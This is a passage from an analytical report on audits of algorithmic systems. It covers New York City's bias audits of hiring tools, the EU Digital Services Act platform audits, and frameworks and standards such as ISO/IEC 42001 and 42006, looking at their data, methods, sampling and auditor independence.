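The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer in this group might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report where the students didn't find it. It might also be hiding an audit, which would be a breach. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because whether a tool is covered depends on how much weight the employer gives it internally. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", where researchers can count the employers that visibly comply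 but can't calculate how many do not.

Employers also have reasons not to publish. The preprint of *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500) and notes that a discrimination case could cost far more. A low published ratio could help someone bring such a case. Employers with poor results have the strongest motive to claim an exemption, so the published audits may show better results than is typical of the tools in use. Nearly all the impact ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers withheld worse results.

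Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024 (16 according to the preprint of *Auditing Work*). The researchers blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. In nine of the interviews, auditors mentioned the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients, even though the law sets no pass mark. Some auditors with published audits declined to take part, so the interviews may not represent all auditors.

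### Inside 116 audits

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Because the city keeps no central register, this took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one position. Some organisations posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly.

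| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No date of first use found, although the law requires it | 86% |
| No job or position found | 62% |

The first figure does not necessarily contradict Wright and colleagues, because they counted individual ratios. An audit with 23 ratios needs only one below 0.8 to enter the 53%, and some groups are so small that chance alone could produce a ratio that low. All the low ratios came from comparisons that involved race or ethnicity, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the disadvantaged group was non-white and its rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The others showed no clear pattern.

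A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the rules define the denominator as the rate of the most selected group. Most of these cases came from DCI Consulting Group's audits of tools from the vendor HireVue. DCI's method of combining data sometimes used a different group's rate as the denominator. The 54% is therefore better evidence of how one auditor read the rules than of general confusion about them.

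Another auditor seems to have chosen the comparator only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data. The rules let auditors leave smaller groups out of the impact ratios. Suppose a group below 2% has a selection rate of 60%, the next highest group has 50% and a third has 42%. The third group's impact ratio is 0.70 if the smallest group is the comparator and 0.84 if the next highest group is, so two auditors using the same metric could disagree about whether the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule.

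In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) want the city to abolish the 2% exemption. In census figures for New York, Native American and Pacific Islander residents fall far below 2%, as do men and women of two or more races when counted separately. The exemption can therefore exclude groups the law should protect. However, a ratio based on a handful of people provides little information, and the rules still require the auditor to publish an excluded group's size and selection rate. If the auditor does so, readers can calculate the missing ratio.

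### Invented applicants and pooled employers

The rules normally require data from actual use of the tool. An auditor may use test data instead if there is too little actual-use data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department has not defined this phrase or set any requirements for test data. Of the 44 reports, 75% relied on data from actual use and 16% on test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of data in the other 9%.

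In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Random scores are expected to produce an impact ratio near 1, so that result does not show how the tool treats real applicants.

Data from actual use can also mislead, because an auditor may pool data from several employers. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose employer A uses a tool to select 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. Employer B uses the same tool to select 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women. Together, they select 300 of 600 men and 275 of 600 women, so the pooled ratio is 0.92. Both employers can publish this figure, and an applicant to employer A would have no way to see the disparity there.

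Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers, including JetBlue, Pfizer and the retailer Burlington, reported identical results for HireVue tools. Pooling data across employers might explain this, but the reports didn't make clear whether it did. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

Some reports also contained selection rates that did not match the applicant counts beside them. The department's own worked example has a similar fault. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, with an impact ratio of 0.97. Its table by race and sex lists 205 Hispanic men and 190 Hispanic women, of whom 172 were selected. The figures in the second table would give a ratio of about 0.84. Thirteen people of unknown sex could explain the difference in applicants, but not the 32 extra selections.

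Despite these weaknesses, some companies drew confident conclusions. One dashboard based only on test data marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm that reported a failure.

### How much could the missing applicants change?

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. The rules forbid auditors from inferring it, so auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report only how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the excluded applicants could change each result.

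Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race. In the extreme case, all *x* belong to this group. If the tool rejected all of them, the group's true selection rate is s / (n + x). If it selected all of them, the rate is (s + x) / (n + x). The true rate must therefore lie within these limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

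Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio. Gerchick and colleagues hold that group's rate constant.

The department's worked example has 390 Black applicants, of whom 170 were selected, and 250 applicants whose race or sex is unknown. For simplicity, we assume that race is unknown for all 250. White applicants have the highest selection rate, at 51.7% (412 of 797).

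| | Selection rate of Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 170 / 390 = 43.6% | 0.84 |
| All 250 are Black and rejected | 170 / 640 = 26.6% | 0.51 |
| All 250 are Black and selected | 420 / 640 = 65.6% | 1.27 |

The published ratio satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the data are compatible with both a severe disadvantage and an advantage. In the real audits that disclosed the number of missing people, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. For groups with very few known applicants, such as Pacific Islanders, even a few missing people meant the ratio could take almost any value.

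The 70% figure is a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. They therefore repeated the calculation assuming that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones. The share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 then fell to 28%. In the example, about 38 of the 250 would be Black, and the bounds would narrow to 0.77 and 0.94.

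Even the 28% is cautious, because the lower bound still assumes that the tool rejected every missing member of the group. If the missing people also had the same selection rates as the known ones, the ratios would not change. The two percentages show how many of the published ratios above 0.8 depend on an assumption about people the auditor left out. They do not estimate how many tools are biased.

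Auditors could narrow the bounds without asking anyone their race, because the employer knows how many people of unknown race the tool selected. Suppose it selected 110 of the 250 and rejected 140. At worst, all 140 rejected people were Black and none of the 110 selected were, which gives a rate of 170 / 530 and a ratio of 0.62. At best, the reverse is true and the ratio is 1.08, again holding the white selection rate constant. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish outcomes for people of unknown race or sex, which the rules do not require.

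### The Comptroller's check on the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question. Applicants are also badly placed to complain because they seldom know how much weight an employer gives a score.

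The department had also examined 32 companies with published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these violations, but the comparison is strong evidence that the department's checks were weak. It can't show how many employers should have published an audit and did not, because the 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from published audits.

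The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and record complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, monitor the yearly audits and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Enforcement is therefore likely to remain weakest against employers that disclose nothing.

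Both accounts come from firms with a stake in the law. DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, the auditor that calculated most of the ratios above 1. But the two accounts agree on the main figures, and DCI had little to gain from publicising doubts about audit quality.

### What the published figures made possible

The law gave outsiders figures they could reanalyse. Gerchick and colleagues merged audits by 11 firms into one public dataset, which would have been much harder if each firm had chosen its own fairness metric. They could also recognise that a ratio above 1 departed from the rules, because the rules define how to calculate it.

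There is no good evidence on whether the law has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues think it is impossible to tell from the published record, because nobody knows which employers use the tools or what happened before the audits began.

Most of the problems came from outside the formula, from things such as the definition of a covered tool, the source of the data and the lack of checks. Gerchick and colleagues suggest requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and having the agency keep every version of the audit in a public archive. Each audit would identify the version of the tool and report disparities at all cut-offs, not just the median. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells bias audits, propose that regulators fully test a small random sample of the audited systems, because auditors otherwise depend on data from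 the company being audited.

New York City's first two drafts of the rules required employers to publish rates and ratios. The final version also required the number of applicants in each group and the number whose race or sex was unknown. This small addition was especially useful because, without those counts, Gerchick and colleagues could not have calculated their bounds, and readers could not have distinguished a ratio based on nearly all applicants from one that left most of them out.

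## What happens when auditors choose their own methods?

Unlike New York City, which prescribed the formula for its hiring audits, the European Union lets auditors of the largest online platforms choose their own methods. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than about 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire a third-party auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply with the Act.

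The audits cover dozens of duties. Many have little to do with AI, such as answering complaints on time, but others concern the algorithms that recommend posts, target advertisements or identify children. AI chatbots are also starting to fall under these rules. The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A new service's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, so ChatGPT's should start around the end of 2026.

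### What the law asks of the evidence

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024) sets out the detailed rules. For each duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" with a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute. The evidence must be sufficient, appropriate and reliable, even when it comes from the platform. The auditor must assess compliance directly and also examine the platform's internal controls, which are the processes it uses to monitor its own compliance.

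According to the regulation's introductory recitals, audits of algorithms should include tests. An auditor could recalculate a system's accuracy, run the system in a simulated environment, collect data from the live platform or try to trick the system. The auditor may work from a sample but must justify its size and selection. If a system is personalised, the auditor should, for example, sample from different groups of users or state the margin of error.

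None of this sets a metric or an acceptance criterion. Auditors should instead base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner, and Facebook defines this as within 72 hours. If an auditor finds that Facebook meets this limit but considers 72 hours too slow, the conclusion under the recitals should be "positive with comments", so a lax benchmark does not necessarily lead to a negative conclusion.

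Holznagel (2025) read most of the first audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA), published at the end of 2024, for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. For Facebook, the accounting firm EY copied the text of the Act as its criteria and added the management's definitions where there were any. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel argues that auditors must interpret the Act themselves, because Article 37 requires them to assess whether a platform complies with the law, not with its own reading of it. The recital on benchmarks makes EY's approach easier to defend than Holznagel allows, but the approach allows two platforms to pass on the same duty under different standards.

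Auditors can set their own criteria. FTI Consulting, which audited X, used readability tests to check whether the platform's terms were in plain language and disclosed the benchmark.

### How ISAE 3000 works

The first auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five techniques that the standard takes from financial auditing. The table gives examples of how an auditor might apply them to the Act's duty to offer users a feed that is not based on profiling.

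| Technique | What the auditor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines records, code or settings | Reads the code that turns profiling off |
| Observation | Watches someone else carry out a process | Watches an engineer turn profiling off |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the system | Asks which data the feed still uses |
| Confirmation | Gets evidence directly from a third party | Asks a contractor which user data it receives |
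| Re-performance | Carries out the process independently | Turns profiling off on a test account and checks the feed |

Solarova and colleagues object that these techniques assess a system at a single moment. A single assessment is enough for an accounting control, which will probably work the same way tomorrow unless someone changes it. But a recommendation algorithm keeps learning from new data, and the company may be running several experimental versions at once.

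The claim that traditional auditing cannot overcome this limit seems too strong, because its techniques allow continuous testing even though they do not require it. An auditor could repeat the re-performance test every month with new accounts, and the delegated regulation requires the audit to cover the whole period since the previous one.

### Three duties on four platforms

Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY had audited the first three platforms, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The researchers chose three duties that involve algorithms, which gave them twelve comparisons. Two members of the team independently read about 180 pages of reports, recording the auditors' methods, evidence, stated limits and conclusions.

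| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed works | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence on all changes to the system during the period |
| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Reported that YouTube separates minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without a figure or method | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors | No comparable test reported |
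| Do not target advertisements using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that advertisers are contractually responsible for the data they use | Tested that the system blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

EY's test on YouTube showed that the options had some effect on recommendations, but not how much. Its check on Facebook showed only that users could find the options. Such a check can miss problems that appear after a user selects an option. Holznagel gives the example of campaign groups' complaints that Facebook and Instagram do not keep the non-profiling feed switched on, a problem EY's reports did not mention.

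The tests for sensitive data have similar gaps. Under YouTube's restrictions, an advertiser who wants to reach pregnant women can't select "pregnant", but may still be able to select an interest in baby names. TikTok's filter might block the word but miss an advertisement that avoids it. A contract shows who is responsible for a violation, but not whether one has occurred.

EY used different methods for YouTube and for Meta's platforms, so methods don't vary only between firms. Some variation is reasonable because the platforms work differently. But EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, even though people use those two platforms differently.

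The choice of method also mattered little for the verdict on another duty, letting users declare that a post is advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audit reports on eight platforms popular with influencers. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, but they found all eight platforms compliant.

### Did auditors pay a price for admitting limits?

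Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted it could not fully assess something. The other platforms received positive conclusions on similar questions, although EY provided little evidence for some of its claims. If this pattern holds generally, a platform would benefit from hiring an auditor who writes confidently and discloses little.

The evidence for a general pattern is thin, since these negative conclusions all come from one report by one firm. TikTok may have kept poor records of changes to its algorithm, which could explain both KPMG's admission and its negative conclusion. EY also admitted limits, though in a different place. Holznagel found a general statement in EY's YouTube report that the firm gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithms. A reader who looked only at EY's positive conclusion on YouTube's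 recommendation options would not see this caveat. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements.

One of the twelve comparisons is also uneven. For TikTok, Solarova and colleagues cite KPMG's refusal to give a conclusion on the general duty to protect minors, not on the specific ban on profiled advertising. EY had also refused to give a conclusion on that general duty for Facebook, so the comparison does not show that KPMG was more cautious than EY about minors.

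Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of the reports, so the accuracy figures and test procedures they found missing may be in the confidential annexes. They could not check whether the auditors had carried out the work described in the reports. They also covered only four of the eight social media platforms audited in that round, and were themselves proposing an alternative method. Even so, the public versions should explain why an auditor reached a conclusion, and several do not.

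### What changed in later rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 platforms and search engines in the second round of audits. It found that results had improved.

| Conclusions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors reached no negative conclusions on recommendation algorithms in the second round, compared with 13% to 25% in the first, depending on the duty. They still said that many platforms gave too little detail about how their algorithms weight different factors. Several platforms had stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether, though technical errors occasionally let some through. Auditors also found that many platforms lacked robust procedures for reviewing how they process sensitive data.

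The percentages probably reflect some real improvement, but they leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. On the general duty to protect minors, for instance, auditors could not reach a conclusion for 14% of platforms. Four platforms were also new to the second round. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

Auditors' methods did not become much more consistent. Only some reports listed the testing method for every duty. On protecting minors, auditors still differed in whether they examined the platform's controls, tested compliance directly or did both.

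The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their protection of minors with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. This gives auditors a common reference in place of each company's own benchmark. For example, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row after the company again refused to introduce age verification across its site. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that this would push users to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. Some reports are still to come, so it is too early to tell whether the guidelines have made auditors' tests more alike.

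### How much can a sample of 25 show?

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) examined how the first-round auditors chose samples. EY disclosed the clearest rule. For events that occurred more than 250 times, such as user reports of illegal content, EY checked 25 cases. For less frequent events, it checked 10%, with a minimum of five. If it found an exception among the 25, it checked at least 15 more. KPMG sampled at random and took larger samples for controls it rated as riskier. Deloitte sometimes used statistical sampling and sometimes its own judgement, but did not explain when it used each.

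If an auditor checks 25 random cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/25)). One error in an extended sample of 40 gives almost the same upper limit, so the extension keeps assurance roughly constant but does not make it high. If 5% of a platform's decisions were wrong, a sample of 25 would contain no errors 28% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, an auditor would need 59 cases without an error.

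An auditor learns about as much from a random sample of 25 cases whether a platform has made 3,000 decisions or 30 million. A small sample can be enough when a simple program treats every case identically and the auditor has inspected its code. It is much weaker evidence about human moderators' decisions or personalised feeds. The EU has 24 official languages, so 25 cases would provide about one per language, and the auditor could easily miss that a platform moderates Maltese or Estonian badly.

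Sekwenz and colleagues recommend sampling separately for different risks, countries and languages. At least two people should judge each item using written instructions, and the auditor should report how closely they agree, using a measure such as Cohen's kappa. A group of experts would settle the remaining disagreements. These steps would show whether one audit team applies its own standard consistently, though two teams could still write different instructions.

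### Checking a platform's figures against each other

An auditor can find some problems without choosing a metric, by checking whether a platform's own figures agree. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) did this for Instagram, comparing the number of terminated accounts in its transparency reports with the number in the EU's public database, to which platforms must submit the reason for each moderation decision.

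| Transparency report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

The gap changed direction in the fourth report, so a constant rate of missing entries cannot explain it. Instagram uses "account termination" in one source and "account restriction" in the other, and the two terms may cover different actions. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, EY noted in its first audit that Instagram had no fully standardised process for reconciling the two sources. An auditor with access to the underlying records could match a sample of terminated accounts to their database entries, which outsiders cannot do.

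Another of their findings is less serious than it looks. Instagram's first report gave no category for 71.4 million of the 76.3 million items removed. The total explicitly includes unlisted "other violations", so the gap does not indicate an arithmetical error, but readers could not tell why Instagram had removed 94% of the content. Much of it was probably spam, which became a separate category in the next report and accounted for 29.6 million of 37.0 million removals.

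These problems may extend beyond Instagram. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined audit reports from 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency practices.

### Audits with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose supplementing document checks with simulated users, or "sock puppets". The auditor turns a question into scenarios, each with a user profile and a series of actions. Programs or paid participants then carry out the actions on the live platform, and the auditor records and analyses its responses.

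Auditors who choose their own methods can find errors that an inspection of the platform's documentation would miss. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the explanations TikTok gives for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment, TikTok gave the explanation that they "commented on similar videos". These explanations would have misled an auditor who relied on them as evidence.

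For the ban on profiled advertising to minors, Solarova and colleagues outline an audit with two sets of accounts, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. The auditor gives both sets the same mix of interests, such as gaming and fitness, and builds up a history for each account by watching videos on those topics. The auditor then runs the accounts for up to an hour a day for 20 days and counts the advertisements that match their interests. If the minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer of these advertisements than the adults' accounts, the auditor concludes that the platform profiles minors.

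That decision rule has serious flaws. With few accounts, even a large difference may not be statistically significant, so a small audit would tend to find the platform guilty. A platform that profiles minors only slightly less than adults could pass if the audit used many accounts. And a gaming advertisement beside a gaming video may have been chosen because of the video, not the user's profile.

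A better test would compare minors' accounts with each other. The auditor could give half of them a history of gaming videos and half a history of fitness videos, then show all of them the same new videos. If the gaming accounts consistently saw more gaming advertisements than the fitness accounts, their history must have influenced the selection. The auditor would need to decide in advance how large a difference counts and use enough accounts to detect it.

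Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users also have practical weaknesses. Auditors need different software for each platform and question, and platforms change often. Researchers usually write the scenarios by hand, so the accounts behave less naturally than real people and cover only a small part of what they do. Results are often hard to replicate, and choices such as the length of a session can change the conclusion. Two auditors would therefore need to agree on the accounts and their behaviour as well as the metric. The method also can't show how a company handles complaints or assigns responsibility, so it can't replace the rest of the audit.

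### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The delegated regulation contains several safeguards for the auditor's independence. A platform may not influence the auditor's methods or conclusions, and it must check that the auditor has not sold it related consulting services. The contract between them must be attached to the audit report. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the following year.

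Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X's auditor, FTI, was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on how a platform assesses and reduces risks to society. Among other things, FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithm affects those risks. X declined to implement FTI's recommendations on assessing and reducing them, citing legal uncertainty and the European Commission's open investigation. It then replaced FTI with BDO.

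BDO follows guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. Under this guidance, auditors should often withhold a conclusion on a duty if the Commission is investigating the platform's compliance with it, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. In the first round, auditors gave four platforms no conclusion on major risk duties for this reason. Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in the Act. The practice also removes independent scrutiny from the duties where regulators already suspect a problem.

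The timing suggests that X wanted a less critical auditor, but does not prove it. Other EU audit regimes require companies to change auditors periodically, and AliExpress changed its auditor too. Pornhub kept FTI after a negative conclusion, so auditors do not always lose clients by criticising them. However, EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and such firms may also hope to sell other services to the technology industry.

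Solarova and colleagues mention mandatory rotation and publicly funded auditors as possible remedies. With rotation alone, a platform could still choose a more lenient firm each time. The Commission could prevent this by assigning the auditor, even if the platform still paid for the audit.

### Would two auditors reach the same conclusion?

AI auditors have fewer shared tools and metrics than accountants, so some disagreement is likely. Verma and colleagues also blame poor documentation. Developers often work on several projects at once and treat records of how they prepared and checked their data as optional. Auditors who lack these records, as some did in New York, have to decide for themselves whether the remaining evidence is enough.

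None of these studies of DSA audits compared two auditors' independent assessments of the same platform over the same period. Solarova and colleagues compared different platforms, so they cannot separate differences between auditors from differences between platforms. FTI and BDO both audited X, but in different years, and BDO withheld conclusions where the Commission was investigating.

The second round contains one direct sign of inconsistency between auditors. According to KPMG's analysis, BDO reached no negative conclusion on any of X's individual duties but still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. EY responded to open investigations into Facebook and Instagram by giving no overall opinion.

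The Commission could measure how far auditors agree by having a second firm repeat part of an audit. Both firms would get the same access and work without seeing each other's results. To find out where the firms diverge, the Commission could first let them choose their own criteria and tests, then have two other firms repeat the exercise with criteria and tests it prescribes.

Two auditors who assigned conclusions at random in the second round's proportions would agree on about 65% of duties (0.79² + 0.15² + 0.06²), because most conclusions are positive. The Commission should therefore correct the agreement rate for chance and include enough duties with suspected violations to show whether both auditors find them.

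## What do audit frameworks and standards fix, and what do they leave open?

New York City prescribed a metric for its hiring audits but no pass mark. The EU prescribed three possible conclusions for its platform audits but no metrics. An audit has at least six parts, and a law, standard or framework can fix some of them and leave the rest to the auditor:

- The object is what the auditor examines, such as one version of an applicant-ranking tool or the vendor's whole approach to AI.
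- The metric might be an impact ratio.
- The acceptance criterion might be the four-fifths rule.
- The procedure is the order of work and the evidence the auditor must collect.
- The report is what the auditor must disclose, and to whom.
- Auditor competence is the training and experience the auditor needs.

### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for a company's own audit team to follow before a product launch. Each stage produces documents that later readers can check.

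1. Scoping: the auditors review the intended use and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. Mapping: they record who is building the system and how its parts fit together, and interview the staff. They also begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documentation on the data and models, and use a checklist to find gaps.
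4. Testing: they try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's ethical principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write a summary report.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. In the mapping stage, the auditors realise that the booth may not work for people who smile differently, such as some autistic people. The documentation shows that about 78% of the people in the training images were 45 or younger. The auditors could recommend training on more varied images and leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The same five stages might lead the company to cancel a second invented product, which screens families for child abuse.

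The procedure is detailed, but the acceptance criterion comes from the company's principles, which may be as vague as "fairness". Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal a system's performance must be across groups. They suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but do not propose any. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests. An outside auditor could still use the documents, which would otherwise be hard to reconstruct after launch.

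### Three linked audits

Mökander and colleagues want third-party auditors to carry out all three of their audits (governance, model and application). Governance auditors need the most access, including to staff, facilities and internal records. Model auditors need access to the model and its training data. Application auditors usually need only to submit inputs, observe outputs and read the public documentation.

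Each audit supplies evidence for the others. If the model auditor reports that the language model underlying the applicant-ranking tool handles Portuguese poorly, the application auditor checks whether the vendor sells the tool to employers who receive Portuguese CVs. If the application auditor finds that the tool rejects people with career breaks, the governance auditor checks whether the model's developer has a way to receive and act on such findings.

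Mökander and colleagues suggest that model auditors test at least performance, robustness, truthfulness and information security, which includes how easily an attacker can extract training data. They chose these properties because they relate to social risks, carry over to applications and can be measured with existing tools. They name benchmarks for several of these properties but set no minimum scores. Discrimination is mainly a matter for application auditors, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the local law.

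They also leave open who should do the auditing. Private firms may adapt fastest but depend on good relations with their clients. A government agency could make audits more uniform and independent, but might delay new products. Industry bodies, non-profits and international organisations are other options. The three audits also require different skills, so one organisation may not be able to do them all.

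### Turning a law into criteria

A law is often too general for an auditor to apply directly. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes a "criterion audit", which breaks a law or standard into criteria that an auditor can clearly judge as met or unmet. The auditor first learns how the system works. The company then submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor verifies it, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion and an overall opinion, and certifies the outcome.

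The framework has 14 criteria for New York's hiring law. Eight concern the impact analysis, including the definitions of the tool, the data and what counts as selection. Three require the company to make someone accountable for the risk of bias, and three require a risk assessment. The auditors are supposed to share what they learn. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor of the impact analysis should ask whether the selection rate accounts for this.

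The law explicitly requires only the impact analysis. The framework's designers added the other six criteria because they consider such an analysis unreliable if nobody at the company is responsible for it. This is reasonable, but a vendor that fails a criterion audit could then hire a firm that checks only the legal minimum. The designers warn of this "opinion shopping", a term from financial auditing. They all work for a company that sells these audits, so they would benefit from stricter rules for their competitors, but vendors do have an incentive to look for a more lenient auditor.

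In this version of the audit, the company runs the tests and the auditor checks them. The designers argue that auditors are less impartial when they judge their own tests, though they concede that having auditors run the tests may better prevent rubber-stamping. The company also chooses what to test, which seems a larger risk than auditors favouring their own calculations when others can repeat them.

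### A graded review, tried on two real systems

Kim and colleagues developed a method that outside assessors could apply to many kinds of AI system. The assessors interview people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to members of affected communities, and collect data, code and documents. For each stage of the system's life, they grade the process and the outcome separately on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". A team might get a high process grade for studying how staff currently do a task, but a low outcome grade because its tool does not fit into that work.

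The report then gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessors had too little access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool for tagging business documents, which a large firm had already abandoned, and on a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. The firm's leaders had pushed for an AI product despite little evidence that it was feasible, and the team had not adequately consulted the intended users. One team member described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

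An error rate would not have revealed either problem. However, the researchers collected no data on outcomes, such as the models' performance, so they tried only half of their method. They had used interviews about the document tool to design the grading scale, so the scale's fit with that tool is weak evidence that it works elsewhere. Six experts generally found the method sound after a ten-minute presentation, but three of them warned that it could produce errors, for instance if assessors judged the same evidence differently. The researchers did not have two teams grade the same system, which would have shown how often this happens.

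### Certifying the management, and the certifiers

Companies can already get a certificate for how they manage AI under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO, 2023). It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, assess the impact of its systems, monitor performance, conduct internal audits and correct failures, but it can choose its own methods for managing risk and data quality.

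Certification therefore covers the organisation's management system, not its products. Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool is certified and the tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 at one employer. The certifier should ask whether the vendor noticed the disparity and how it responded, but the certificate does not mean that the ratio is acceptable.

ISO (2025) followed with ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. It supplements an existing standard for certification bodies with AI-specific rules on conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, audit time, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. It also includes worked examples for calculating audit time and a certificate template. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, justifies the specific competence criteria on the grounds that this certification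 market is new. Of the instruments in this section, ISO/IEC 42006 has the most developed rules on auditor competence.

### Risk frameworks, test standards and the AI Act

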